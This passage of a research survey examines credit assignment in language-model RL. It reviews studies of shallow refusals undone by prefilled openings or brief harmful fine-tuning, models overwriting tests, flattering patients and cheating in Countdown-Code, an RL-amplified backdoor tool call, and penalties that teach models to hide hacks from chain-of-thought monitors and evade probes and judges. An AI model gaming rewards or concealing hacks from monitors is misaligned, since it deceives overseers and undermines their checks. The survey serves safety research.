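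The published mathematics averages show larger gains (4.1 and 2.7 points) because they count AIME 2024 twice, once with a single attempt and once with 16. The table above leaves out the 16-attempt score. Le and colleagues don't report the number of runs. Several GRPO scores work out to a fractional number of problems, such as 8.67 out of 30, so they are probably averages over three runs or evaluations. The matching TR-GRPO scores are whole numbers of problems.

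### Supervised training and the forks

Wang and colleagues suggest that uncertain tokens could explain an earlier finding that reinforcement learning generalizes to new rules while supervised fine-tuning tends to memorize. They think a model stays flexible if it remains uncertain at the forks in its reasoning. RLVR largely preserved that uncertainty in Qwen3-14B. After 1,360 training steps, 87% of the positions with the highest entropy were the same as in the base model, and the most uncertain positions had become more uncertain. Supervised fine-tuning instead pushes the model towards the one token in the example.

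If this is right, a token mask could have opposite effects in the two kinds of training. Limiting a supervised loss to the forks would focus it where the example solution rules out the most alternatives, which could make the model's outputs less varied. Leaving the forks out would protect variety but remove much of what the model learns from the example. The outcome should also depend on the data, because a model trained on several solutions to each problem learns to stay uncertain between them. Wang and colleagues offered the idea as a hypothesis and did not test it by fine-tuning on selected tokens.

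### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied how training teaches models to refuse harmful requests. They compared the next-token predictions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with those of the models' safety-trained versions at each token of harmful answers. The predictions differed strongly at the first few tokens and much less after that. The safety-trained Llama model began 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

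Starting a response with a refusal is almost enough by itself to prevent harmful output. When Qi and colleagues made the Llama model without safety training start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For Gemma it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Models learn from ordinary writing, before any safety training, that text beginning with a refusal rarely goes on to comply. A model can therefore score well in safety training by changing only the opening of its responses. Qi and colleagues call this a shortcut and compare it to reward hacking.

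A simple model shows why training can stop there. Let $q$ be the chance that a response opens without a refusal, and $h$ the chance that it then becomes harmful. If refusals never turn harmful, the overall chance of harm is

$$P(\text{harm}) = q\,h, \qquad \frac{\partial P(\text{harm})}{\partial h} = q$$

Suppose the probability $q$ that a response begins by complying is 0.9, and the probability $h$ that such a response becomes harmful is 0.8, so 72% of responses are harmful. Training that lowers $q$ to 0.001 reduces this to 0.08%, but it leaves almost no signal for lowering $h$, because only one response in a thousand begins by complying. If an attacker supplies the opening, $q$ becomes 1 and the chance of harm rises to 80%. Supervised safety training leaves the same gap because people rarely write examples that start to comply and then refuse.

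Qi and colleagues found that when a safety-trained model's response already contained the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful completions rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. Further training could also undo the refusals. Fine-tuning the Llama model on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9% in six update steps, and its predictions for the first tokens changed most. The safety-trained model assigns very low probability to the tokens that begin a harmful answer, so their gradients are large.

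The remedy was to train on responses that begin harmfully and then turn back to a refusal, which supplies the missing signal for $h$. The trained model then differed from the untrained one further into harmful answers, and it often resisted several common attacks better. A separate method made the refusals harder to remove by limiting how far fine-tuning could shift the first tokens' probabilities.

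Later work supports the link between depth and robustness. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with staged preference training. Averaged over three models, staged training raised the suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's measure, and it improved resistance to attacks that supply the start of the response. Standard DPO also suppressed later tokens to some extent, so training can be more or less shallow.

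*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also qualifies the account. It inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a response and examined the model's internal state there. The later the marker was inserted, the easier it was to tell harmful responses from harmless ones. The internal signal of harm therefore grows stronger as a response continues, even when the model's words no longer reflect it. This signal was much clearer at the inserted markers than at the tokens the model had written.

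### Concentration by accident and by design

Standard training methods produce shallow refusals even though they apply their loss to whole responses, without a token mask. The change ends up in the first few tokens because changing those is enough to satisfy the objective. Giving every token equal credit therefore does not prevent a brittle solution. In mathematics, a good opening is not enough, and accuracy stayed near zero when researchers trained only on the first fifth of each response.

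Deliberately concentrating the signal could make the problem worse if it gave the opening tokens extra credit. The model would then learn to refuse sooner, and the signal for later tokens would also disappear sooner. An entropy mask might do this early in training, when refusing and complying are both still likely. Once refusal is nearly certain, the mask would drop those tokens, but the model would still rarely write the harmful openings it needs to learn to recover from. Qi and colleagues' remedies suggest that the choice of training examples matters more here than the choice of tokens within them. However, their limit on changes to the first tokens shows that selecting tokens can help protect the few on which a behaviour depends.

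## Does rewarding outcome-flipping tokens teach shortcuts?

If a reward has a loophole, the token that exploits it is decisive, and a method that concentrates credit on decisive tokens will reinforce it. Uniform credit reinforces that token just as much on average, so concentrating credit can change how fast a model learns a shortcut but doesn't create the incentive. Experiments on reward hacking show that models hack more when problems are hard and when earlier training contained some cheating. These experiments did not compare different ways of dividing credit among tokens, so they don't show whether concentrated credit makes hacking more likely.

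### The token that opens the loophole

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) traces reward hacking to compression. An evaluator reduces many qualities of a response to one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score. Dividing that score more finely among the tokens adds no information about whether the argument was valid.

Suppose that at some point in a response the model has a 5% chance of starting a hack that always scores 1. Otherwise it makes an honest attempt, which scores 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest. The prefix value before the choice is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.335. The token that starts the hack raises it to 1, so its exact advantage is +0.665. In general, if $p$ is the probability of starting the hack and $q$ is the success rate of honest attempts, the two advantages are

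$$A_{\text{hack}} = (1-p)(1-q), \qquad A_{\text{honest}} = -p\,(1-q)$$

The last column of the table divides the hack's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, assuming a large group:

| Honest success rate | Value before the choice | Advantage of the hack | Advantage of an honest attempt | Hack's advantage after GRPO's rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.335 | +0.665 | −0.035 | +1.41 |
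| 0.90 | 0.905 | +0.095 | −0.005 | +0.32 |

A model that already solves most problems honestly gains little by hacking. The advantage of hacking is seven times as large at an honest success rate of 30% as at 90%, or a little over four times as large after rescaling. It disappears only when honest attempts always succeed.

How fast the hack spreads also depends on how common it already is. In the plain policy gradient, a unit step raises the log-odds of starting the hack by

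$$2\,p\,(1-p)(1-q)$$

At an honest success rate of 30%, this is 0.067 when the hack's probability is 5% and 0.007 when it is 0.5%. A rare hack's probability therefore grows slowly at first and then faster.

### What sharper credit can change

Exact token advantages change the noise but not these averages. They remove little of the noise at the fork, because most of it comes from whether the model happens to try the hack at all. If each response has a 5% chance of trying the hack, a group of 16 contains no hack 44% of the time. In the example with a 30% success rate, exact token advantages lower the standard deviation of the update to the hack's log-odds by only about 1%.

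Under uniform credit, thousands of other tokens in the response add noise to the updates of parameters they share with the fork. Exact credit removes this noise, which should speed up learning of both the hack and honest solutions. However, a higher honest success rate reduces the hack's reward advantage.

It is uncertain whether exact credit would reinforce reward hacks or honest reasoning more. A hack can depend on one choice with a large effect, while the accuracy that RLVR adds in mathematics is spread over dozens or hundreds of positions, so the signal at each is weaker. Reducing noise helps weak signals most, so exact credit might favour honest reasoning. This is a conjecture, and practical methods only approximate exact credit.

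Biased weights can have a larger effect because they change the expected update, and they can either speed up or slow down learning of the hack. A choice between two tokens at 5% and 95% has an entropy of 0.20. With a threshold of 0.672, the top-20% entropy mask would exclude the choice from training unless the hack's probability was between about 40% and 60%. Lou and colleagues' method would also slow a rare hack, because it reduces the credit of implausible tokens in successful responses.

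The result changes if the honest path can begin in several ways. The entropy at the fork is then higher, so the mask may keep the fork but drop much of the predictable arithmetic that an honest solution needs, which would favour the hack.

Chen and colleagues warn that, with a learned reward model, very fine-grained credit can also pass the reward model's local quirks on to the policy. Step scores can add new loopholes.

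### The case for precise credit

The opposing argument is that when a response succeeds by luck, uniform credit reinforces its mistakes and irrelevant habits, such as opening with praise for the question. Exact credit does not reinforce such habits, because they don't change the chance of success.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, study how training spreads traits that the reward does not target. Their formalism leads to the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait to its covariance with reproductive success. A simple version is easy to derive for language models. If an update shifts each response's log-probability by a small multiple $\eta$ of its advantage $A$, the average of a trait $z$ changes by

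$$\Delta \bar z \approx \eta\,\text{Cov}(A, z)$$

Their full expression closely tracked the trait changes they measured in models trained with GRPO.

This covariance can be accidental or systematic, and precise credit only helps with the accidental kind. Suppose half of all responses contain a habit that has no effect on success. In a group of 16, the covariance between the habit and the rescaled advantage will typically be about 0.13 above or below zero, a quarter of its largest possible value. Training then makes the habit slightly more or less common by chance. These changes mostly cancel over many groups, but they can also add up, as in genetic drift. Exact credit avoids them because it gives no credit to a habit that doesn't affect success.

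Even precise credit assignment reinforces side effects that systematically follow from the rewarded tokens. For example, if a careful opening leads to both more correct answers and more flattery, reinforcing the opening also increases the flattery.

### Three loopholes and the effect of difficulty

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built three environments in which Qwen3-4B learns to reward hack without being prompted or fine-tuned to do so. They trained with GRPO, using 16 responses per prompt, and repeated every experiment with ten random seeds.

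| Environment | Intended task | Reward | Loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Solve LeetCode problems | 3.0 for passing all tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | Define a function named `run_tests`, which replaces the real tests |
| Medical chat | Give the same advice as a physician | 1.0 for agreeing with the physician, otherwise 0.5 for agreeing with the patient | Accept the patient's own diagnosis, even a wrong one |
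| Biographies | Write an accurate paragraph about a famous person | Scores for detail, correctness and quality | Add many details, including false ones |

The hacks differ in how much they depend on single tokens. In the coding task, the decisive point is where the model defines the test function instead of stopping after its solution. In the medical task, it is where the model names a diagnosis. A padded biography has no decisive point, because each invented fact raises the score a little. Methods that look for a few decisive tokens should therefore affect the first two hacks more than the third.

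The medical environment also shows that a model can benefit from a hack even if the right answer gets more reward. Half of the patients suggest a correct diagnosis and half an incorrect one, so a model that always agrees gets an average reward of about 0.75. Before training, Qwen3-4B answered only about a quarter of the questions correctly. Wong and colleagues call sycophancy suboptimal here because correct answers get more reward, but that is only true for a model that can find the correct answers.

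To test the effect of difficulty, the researchers compared three coding datasets of equal size. Before training, the model solved 20% of the problems in the hard set, 38% in the medium set and 49% in the easy set. The researchers counted a run as hacking if it produced more responses that used the loophole than correct ones. Without a monitor, all ten runs on the hard set ended up hacking, compared with six of ten on the easy set. With so few runs, that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09 by Fisher's exact test). Hacking also took hold about 70 steps later on the easy set, which is a clearer difference (p < 0.001).

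GRPO's formula suggests why. Suppose one of 16 responses to a problem is a hack, and ignore the small reward for code that compiles. If the other 15 all fail, the hack gets an advantage of +3.9. If eight of the 15 succeed, it gets +0.9, and if all of them succeed, it gets zero. Hard datasets contain more problems where all the other responses fail.

Hacking rates barely changed when Wong and colleagues doubled the runs on easier problems to 800 steps, although the simple model of the fork predicts that easier problems slow the hack but never stop it. They suggest that frequent correct responses counteract hacking. They also penalized drift from the starting model throughout, which may help hold back a hack that offers only a small gain.

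### Partial credit for passed tests

Wong and colleagues also replaced the all-or-nothing coding reward with one proportional to the share of tests passed. Hacking took hold slightly later, but the delay was not statistically significant, and the final level of hacking was almost the same. The model found its first hack no later than it did with the all-or-nothing reward. The delay came afterwards, because the first 50 hacks received a lower average advantage.

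GRPO's rescaling may partly explain the small effect. In the example with a 30% success rate, suppose every failed attempt passes half the tests. The hack's advantage then falls from 0.665 to 0.333, but the standard deviation of the rewards also halves, so the rescaled advantage stays at 1.41. The rescaled advantage falls only if some failed attempts pass more tests than others. If half of them pass 20% of the tests and the other half pass 80%, it drops to 0.98.

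This reward is denser than a pass-or-fail score because it distinguishes more outcomes, but it is still a single score for the whole response. Every token in a response got the same credit under both rewards. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about methods that give decisive tokens more credit than others.

Another result from the same study is more relevant to the case for precision. In ten other runs, the researchers used perfect labels to remove every successful hack from the training data. They counted a response as a hack if it replaced the tests and got the problem wrong. The model still learned to hack in four of the ten runs. Responses that replaced the tests but contained a correct solution stayed in the data, and uniform credit reinforced the replacement along with the solution.

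If the model has already written a correct solution, the reward is guaranteed, so the exact credit for then replacing the tests is about zero. If the solution is wrong, the exact credit is large. Token-level credit could have distinguished these cases, and the filter would have removed the second. More precise credit would then change the expected update as well as the noise, because the filter makes the remaining sample unrepresentative. Wong and colleagues did not test token-level credit with this filter.

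### How hacking starts and spreads

Training can only reinforce a hack that the model sometimes tries. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) studies where a model's initial tendency to hack comes from. The model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test. It can cheat by changing the numbers or the target in the answer file, or by rewriting the test to accept anything. The training reward depends only on whether the test passes, but the researchers can check the arithmetic exactly, so they know which passes are genuine.

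Khalifa and colleagues trained eight instruction-tuned models directly with GRPO, and only two learned to hack. The other six got better at the actual task, even though the same loophole was available to them. The researchers then fine-tuned those six on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including the cheats (about 1.2%) that o4-mini sometimes produced when it could not find an answer.

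The models still almost never hacked at the start of reinforcement learning. But the hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B rose steeply within about 100 steps, peaked at 80–90% during training, and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B's rate, however, stayed close to zero, and some of the smaller models hacked in fewer than 20% of cases.

A further experiment kept the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and set the share of cheats at 5%, 10% or 20%. In all three small models tested, hacking started latest with the 5% share. In Llama-3.2-3B, hacking eventually reached about 80% with every share. In Qwen2.5-3B, it ended at about 19% with the 5% share and roughly 45–52% with the other two. The formula for the fork predicts the delay, since a rarer hack receives a smaller push per step. It does not predict Qwen's lower final level, unless these runs ended before the hack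 had finished spreading.

The fine-tuning data also influenced which token became decisive. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was fine-tuned on o4-mini's cheats, almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack on its own, always changed the target to a number it could reach. Both models had the same reward and files, so where the outcome flips depends on what the model is already likely to write as well as on the loophole.

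Models that had learned to hack on *Countdown-Code* also cheated on ordinary programming benchmarks, including HumanEval. There they copied expected values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers instead of rewriting a test file, so they had learned something more general than a particular string of tokens. Reducing the credit given to the tokens in one known hack might leave that general tendency in place.

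Reinforcement learning can make an even rarer behaviour common if it earns enough reward. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) planted a tendency to call an outside tool controlled by an attacker. The tool always returned correct answers, so calling it earned more reward than the models' own attempts. After fine-tuning, the models called it at most 0.2% of the time. After ordinary reinforcement learning, they called it 40–98% of the time on inputs like those in training and 13–30% of the time on held-out ones.

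### Hacks that settle the outcome early

The way the chance of reward develops over a response can also help detect a hack. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, start from the assumption that exploiting a loophole takes less reasoning than solving the problem. Their method, TRACE, cuts a response's reasoning off at several points, forces the model to answer immediately, and measures the average reward $\hat R(u)$ after a fraction $u$ of the reasoning. The score is the area under this curve:

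$$\text{TRACE} = \int_0^1 \hat R(u)\,du$$

The score is 0.9 if the reward jumps from 0 to 1 after 10% of the reasoning, and 0.1 if it jumps after 90%. TRACE flags a response as a hack if its score is higher than the model's average before reinforcement learning.

The quantity $\hat R(u)$ resembles prefix value, except that prefix value lets the model finish its reasoning. This matters for hidden hacks. In one test, the prompt disguised the correct answer as a problem number, and trained models wrote plausible derivations, then switched to the hidden answer at the end. Once a model does this reliably, its prefix value is close to 1 from the first token, so exact credit has nothing left to reinforce in the derivation. Forcing an early answer shows that the model doesn't need the derivation.

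In a second loophole, the verifier accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer, and models learned to put a minus sign in front of whatever they had calculated. One printed response miscounts the arrangements of some books as 115,200 and answers −115,200. Because the minus sign alone gets this wrong answer accepted, exact credit would fall almost entirely on the sign, while uniform credit would also reinforce the faulty counting before it. Both would teach the hack, but exact credit would do less accidental damage to the reasoning.

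The researchers compared TRACE with a larger language model that read the reasoning for signs of cheating. They scored both by F1, which combines the share of hacks found with the share of alarms that are correct, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. For a 3B model trained on leaked answers, TRACE reached nearly 1.0 in mathematics, while the larger model reached about 0.7. In programming, TRACE reached 0.6 and the larger model stayed below 0.1.

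TRACE depends on the hack being quicker than the honest solution, so it could miss a hack that builds up gradually, like the padded biographies. It also needs reasoning that it can cut short. One 1.5B model learned to skip its reasoning altogether, so neither detector could work on it.

### From single hacks to pleasing the grader

A model might also learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, a strategy that works across many loopholes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to observe because, when the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows their intentions.

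Researchers test whether a model follows its grader's preferences or those of its developers or users by changing what it believes those preferences are. They fine-tune two copies of the model on invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one set of documents, the grader prefers one behaviour and the developers or users prefer its opposite. The other set reverses these preferences. If the copies behave differently, the direction of the difference shows whose preference the model follows. The documents describe only what each side prefers, so the model cannot simply copy the behaviour of a model in the text.

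The researchers applied this to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one coding task, the model can complete its work only by breaking a promise to be honest:

| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
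| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In 14 other coding evaluations, which tested harmless style choices such as the type of quotation marks, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose over the run. Its preferences changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers. Training on reward hacking had a similar effect on another model, gpt-oss-120b, whose average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

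The o3 results come from a single training run, and the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect in an open model, Olmo 3, by comparing published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR), and did not find it. This was a small course project, but it suggests that RLVR does not always lead to reward-seeking.

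Reward-seeking could matter for token credit because the same few words might be decisive in many tasks. If a sentence such as "the grader probably checks only the output format" raises the chance of reward in a hundred environments, it gets credit in all of them, unlike a trick that works in only one. A toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the related hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough.

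*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Comparing these pressures between two runs that differ only in how they divide credit among tokens would show whether concentrating credit on decisive tokens favours the hack, the honest solution or neither.

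## Can hacking be reduced by aiming penalties or gradients more precisely?

More precise penalties and gradients have reduced hacking in several experiments, or at least kept it visible, but no method worked in every setting. Some methods act on certain tokens, some on whole responses and some on certain parameters. All need a monitor, a classifier or model that flags unwanted behaviour during training, and each fails differently when the monitor is wrong. The strongest results come from a method that doesn't change the reward but directs what the model learns from flagged responses into parameters that developers later delete.

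### Why a penalty on the output changes the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before the final output, and when a model hacks, the reasoning often reveals it. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) tracked two widespread coding hacks during the training of an OpenAI model. A monitor that read the reasoning as well as the actions caught 95% of instances, while one that saw only actions and outputs caught 60%. In a separate run, the researchers penalized reasoning that the monitor flagged. This helped at first, but with more training the model kept hacking and stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

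The obvious remedy is to penalize only the output and leave the reasoning alone. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, show that this can hide a hack too. Let $z$ be the reasoning, $y$ the output, $R$ the task reward and $P$ a penalty that depends only on $y$. The policy gradient for prompt $x$ is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R-P)\,\nabla\log\pi(z\mid x) + (R-P)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x,z)\big]$$

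The penalty also appears in the first term, so it trains the reasoning too. Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so reasoning that tends to lead to harmless-looking outputs gets more reward.

Penalizing a model for mentioning a shortcut in its output can also train it not to mention the shortcut in its reasoning. Suppose a model's reasoning mentions the shortcut half the time. The output mentions it in 80% of those cases and in 20% of the others. The task reward is always 1, and a monitor that checks only the output subtracts 1 if the shortcut is mentioned there. The expected reward is 0.2 when the reasoning mentions the shortcut, 0.8 when it doesn't, and 0.5 on average. Mentioning the shortcut in the reasoning therefore has an advantage of −0.3, and omitting it has an advantage of +0.3. Better credit assignment would not help, because these advantages are already exact.

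Reward targeting removes the penalty from the reasoning tokens:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla\log\pi(z\mid x) + (R-P)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x,z)\big]$$

In the example, both kinds of reasoning now get an advantage of zero, while training on the output tokens still teaches the model to leave out the shortcut. This update deliberately departs from the policy gradient because it ignores the reasoning's effect on the penalty. MRTPO also gives each reward its own tokens, but it has to estimate which ones are relevant, whereas reward targeting only requires knowing where the reasoning ends.

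The penalty can also reach the reasoning by a second route, through the parameters that all tokens share. Making a word less likely in the output can make it less likely in the reasoning too, and reward targeting doesn't prevent this. Drori and colleagues therefore also tried a setup called mind and face, in which one model writes the reasoning and another writes the output. Separate models alone don't block the first route, because the reasoning model still gets a higher reward when the output avoids the penalty. Only combining separate models with reward targeting keeps the penalty out of the reasoning model's update.

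### Three environments, two successes

Drori and colleagues tested the penalty and both remedies in three environments, with ten runs per setting:

| Environment | Penalty on the output | Effect on the reasoning | Both remedies together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal task whose answer Qwen3-8B can find only by reading the script that checks it | For mentioning the script | Fewer mentions of reading the answer there, though the model nearly always submits it | Mentions return to normal and reward stays high |
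| Factoring the derivative of a polynomial | For writing out the expanded derivative | The expanded derivative disappears | Most of it returns, at the same reward |
| Questions with a random correct answer, which a hint gives away to Qwen3-4B | For mentioning the hint | Far fewer mentions, though the model still uses the hint | Mentions stay near normal, but reward falls almost to zero |

The polynomial task shows that penalizing a model's output can change how it reasons. The penalized behaviour is writing the expanded derivative, so when the expansion disappears from the text, the model has stopped the behaviour rather than hidden it.

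In the hint environment, each remedy on its own also lowered the reward. This may be because the output model has to answer from reasoning that openly mentions the hint and learn to leave the hint out without help from the reasoning model. Drori and colleagues say in their abstract that the remedies improve the trade-off between task performance and readable reasoning, but the remedies did so in only two of the three environments.

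An early version of the terminal experiment appeared in lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025), *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*. The safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in a comment that the hack probably needed little or no reasoning, and that a model trained on one task can learn very specific habits. The later paper added two more tasks, but his first objection still partly applies, because copying an answer from a hint is also easy and the model didn't need to write down the reasoning that disappeared. Earlier studies found that models did not hide reasoning they needed to solve the task, and Drori and colleagues say their results don't contradict this. But Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* notes that needing the reasoning only guarantees that the information is somewhere in it, not that people can understand it.

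### A penalty that Google applied by accident

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning as well. The model then discussed shortcuts less openly, and hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which is the source of both figures and is quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

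The model did not hack less, and features of its solutions that correlate with hacking became 26% more common. If hacks increased by the same proportion, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. The number openly discussed would have fallen from 89 to 80, a drop of only 10%, so the 61% drop overstates how much became hidden. The number of silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46.

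In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the change, and that the indirect effects Drori and colleagues found are not always large. The affected run was small and not part of any production model.

### When a monitor makes hacking unprofitable

A penalty on a whole response lowers the credit of all its tokens, so it doesn't need to locate the hack, but it must outweigh the reward gained by hacking. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues that if breaking a rule still earns more reward than following it after penalties, training favours breaking it, and further training can make the model better at escaping detection.

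In the coding environment of Wong and colleagues, where compiling code earns 0.5 and passing the tests another 3, let the penalty for a flagged response be $3w$. The monitor flags a fraction $d$ of hacks and a fraction $f$ of honest attempts, and honest attempts pass the tests with probability $s$. If all code compiles, a hack earns $3.5 - 3wd$ on average and an honest attempt earns $0.5 + 3s - 3wf$. Honest work pays better if

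$$w\,(d - f) > 1 - s$$

A monitor that is right 90% of the time has $d - f = 0.8$. With $w = 1$ and an honest success rate of 35%, a hack earns 0.80 and an honest attempt earns 1.25, matching the values Wong and colleagues give. At a success rate of 20%, where their model started, both earn 0.80, so harder problems need a better monitor or a larger penalty.

The formula assumes that $d$ stays fixed, but $d$ falls if the model learns to evade the monitor. Wong and colleagues tested two realistic monitors: a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and a judge, the much larger language model Qwen3 235B. Most runs still ended up hacking when they used either monitor as a penalty. Simulated monitors that made random errors, with accuracies of 70% and 90%, did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. A model can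 learn which kinds of hack a real monitor tends to miss, but random errors have no pattern to learn.

A judge's accuracy before training was therefore a poor guide to its performance during training. Four judges performed similarly on a fixed set of examples, but the more capable ones held up better in training. The model solved 19.4% of the problems after training against GLM 5.1, compared with 12.7% after training against Qwen3 235B. Keeping a second judge in reserve was only a partial safeguard. In three runs, accuracy dropped by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30% to 34% for three judges the model had never trained against.

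### Stronger penalties and dropped responses

A larger $w$ lowers the reward for hacking but raises the benefit of evading the monitor. Wong and colleagues varied the size of the penalty, the monitor's threshold, and whether the penalty grew with the monitor's score. Fewer runs hacked when the monitor's share of the total reward was larger (correlation −0.65). With probes, a larger share also correlated with more evasion, but more weakly (magnitude 0.24). At double weight, with a penalty proportional to the probe's score, 40% of the runs ended up giving almost only wrong answers.

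Screening drops flagged responses from training instead of penalizing them, so the model gains nothing directly from lowering a flagged response's score. Screening with probes prevented the shift in internal activations that penalties had caused, but the model still learned hacks that the probe had never been able to detect. Screening brought no benefit when judges did the flagging.

Probes trained on hacks from earlier runs in the same environment did better. When the researchers repeated those runs with the same random seeds, none of them hacked and the internal activations did not shift. With new seeds, the probes still suppressed hacking, but the activations shifted about as much as with the original probe. Monitoring was therefore most reliable when the probe was fitted to the run it supervised, which is rarely practical for developers.

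Wong and colleagues then combined the measures that had worked, using more sensitive thresholds, easier problems, and either a stronger judge or screening with a probe. In the medical environment, this reduced sycophancy by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography environment, the improved judge cut invented details by 86 points, while the improved probe cut them by only 9. That probe caught 68% of the hacks in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning.

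### Discounting responses that resemble shortcuts

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, use a signal from inside the model to reduce a response's advantage. They trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on LeetCode problems, with the same rewards as Wong and colleagues, and let the models overwrite the test function. Hacking developed in three phases in all five runs of each model:

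1. For about ten steps, the models often tried to replace the tests, but their own solutions failed the replacements.
2. Until about step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems and seldom succeeded.
3. After that they returned to hacking, this time with tests that always passed.

The return to hacking depended on how much reward honest work earned. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini never went back to hacking, though Llama did. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct responses could contribute to each update, from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking. This is more direct evidence than comparing easy and hard datasets, because the problems stayed the same.

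Wu and Tang built the internal signal by writing pairs of sentences unrelated to programming, one describing a shortcut and the other honest work. The direction $d$ is the difference between the model's internal states on the two sentences, averaged over 60 pairs. A response with internal state $h_i$ gets the score $s_i = h_i \cdot d$. A random hack scored higher than a random non-hack 97% of the time. When the score used directions for verbosity, formality or code style instead, this happened only 51–57% of the time, which is close to chance.

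The method standardizes the scores within each GRPO group, which gives $z_i$, and changes the rewards before GRPO computes the advantages. The better of its two versions is

$$r_i' = r_i\,\big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z_i)\big) \quad \text{if } z_i > 0$$

and leaves the other rewards unchanged. The choice of $\alpha$ matters a great deal. Take a successful hack worth 3.5 with a score one standard deviation above average. With $\alpha = 1$ its reward falls to 0.94, still more than the 0.5 for an honest failure, and Phi-4-mini ended up hacking in 84.0% of cases. With $\alpha = 2$ the reward becomes −1.6, and the hacking rate dropped to 24.9%. At that setting the method is no longer a discount, because it turns the reward of a typical hack into a penalty.

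The table shows results with $\alpha = 2$. Wu and Tang measured hacking when the model had access to the test function, and the share of problems solved when it didn't.

| Training | Hacking, Phi-4-mini | Solved, Phi-4-mini | Hacking, Llama-3.2-3B | Solved, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Shortcut direction removed while generating | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
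| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Fixed deduction based on the score | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Reward multiplied as above | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No loophole during training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The method beat the judge by 7 to 9 points, but hacking was still far more common than without the loophole. It cut hacking from 79.0% to 18.1% in Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% in Qwen3-8B. Wu and Tang chose $\alpha$ using Phi-4-mini's hacking rate and accuracy, so the results for the other models are the fairer test.

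Because the score is relative to the group, some responses score above average even when none are hacks. By the formula, correct responses among them lose all their reward or more. This did little harm when training offered no loophole, where Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of problems with the method and 15.2% without it. When every response in a group is a hack, the method favors hacks that the probe scores as less like shortcuts. Wu and Tang found that the shortcut direction hardly changed during training, but they checked models that were not rewarded for evading it. Wong and colleagues' results with probes suggest that such a reward can matter.

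### GRAFT: putting the hack where it can be deleted

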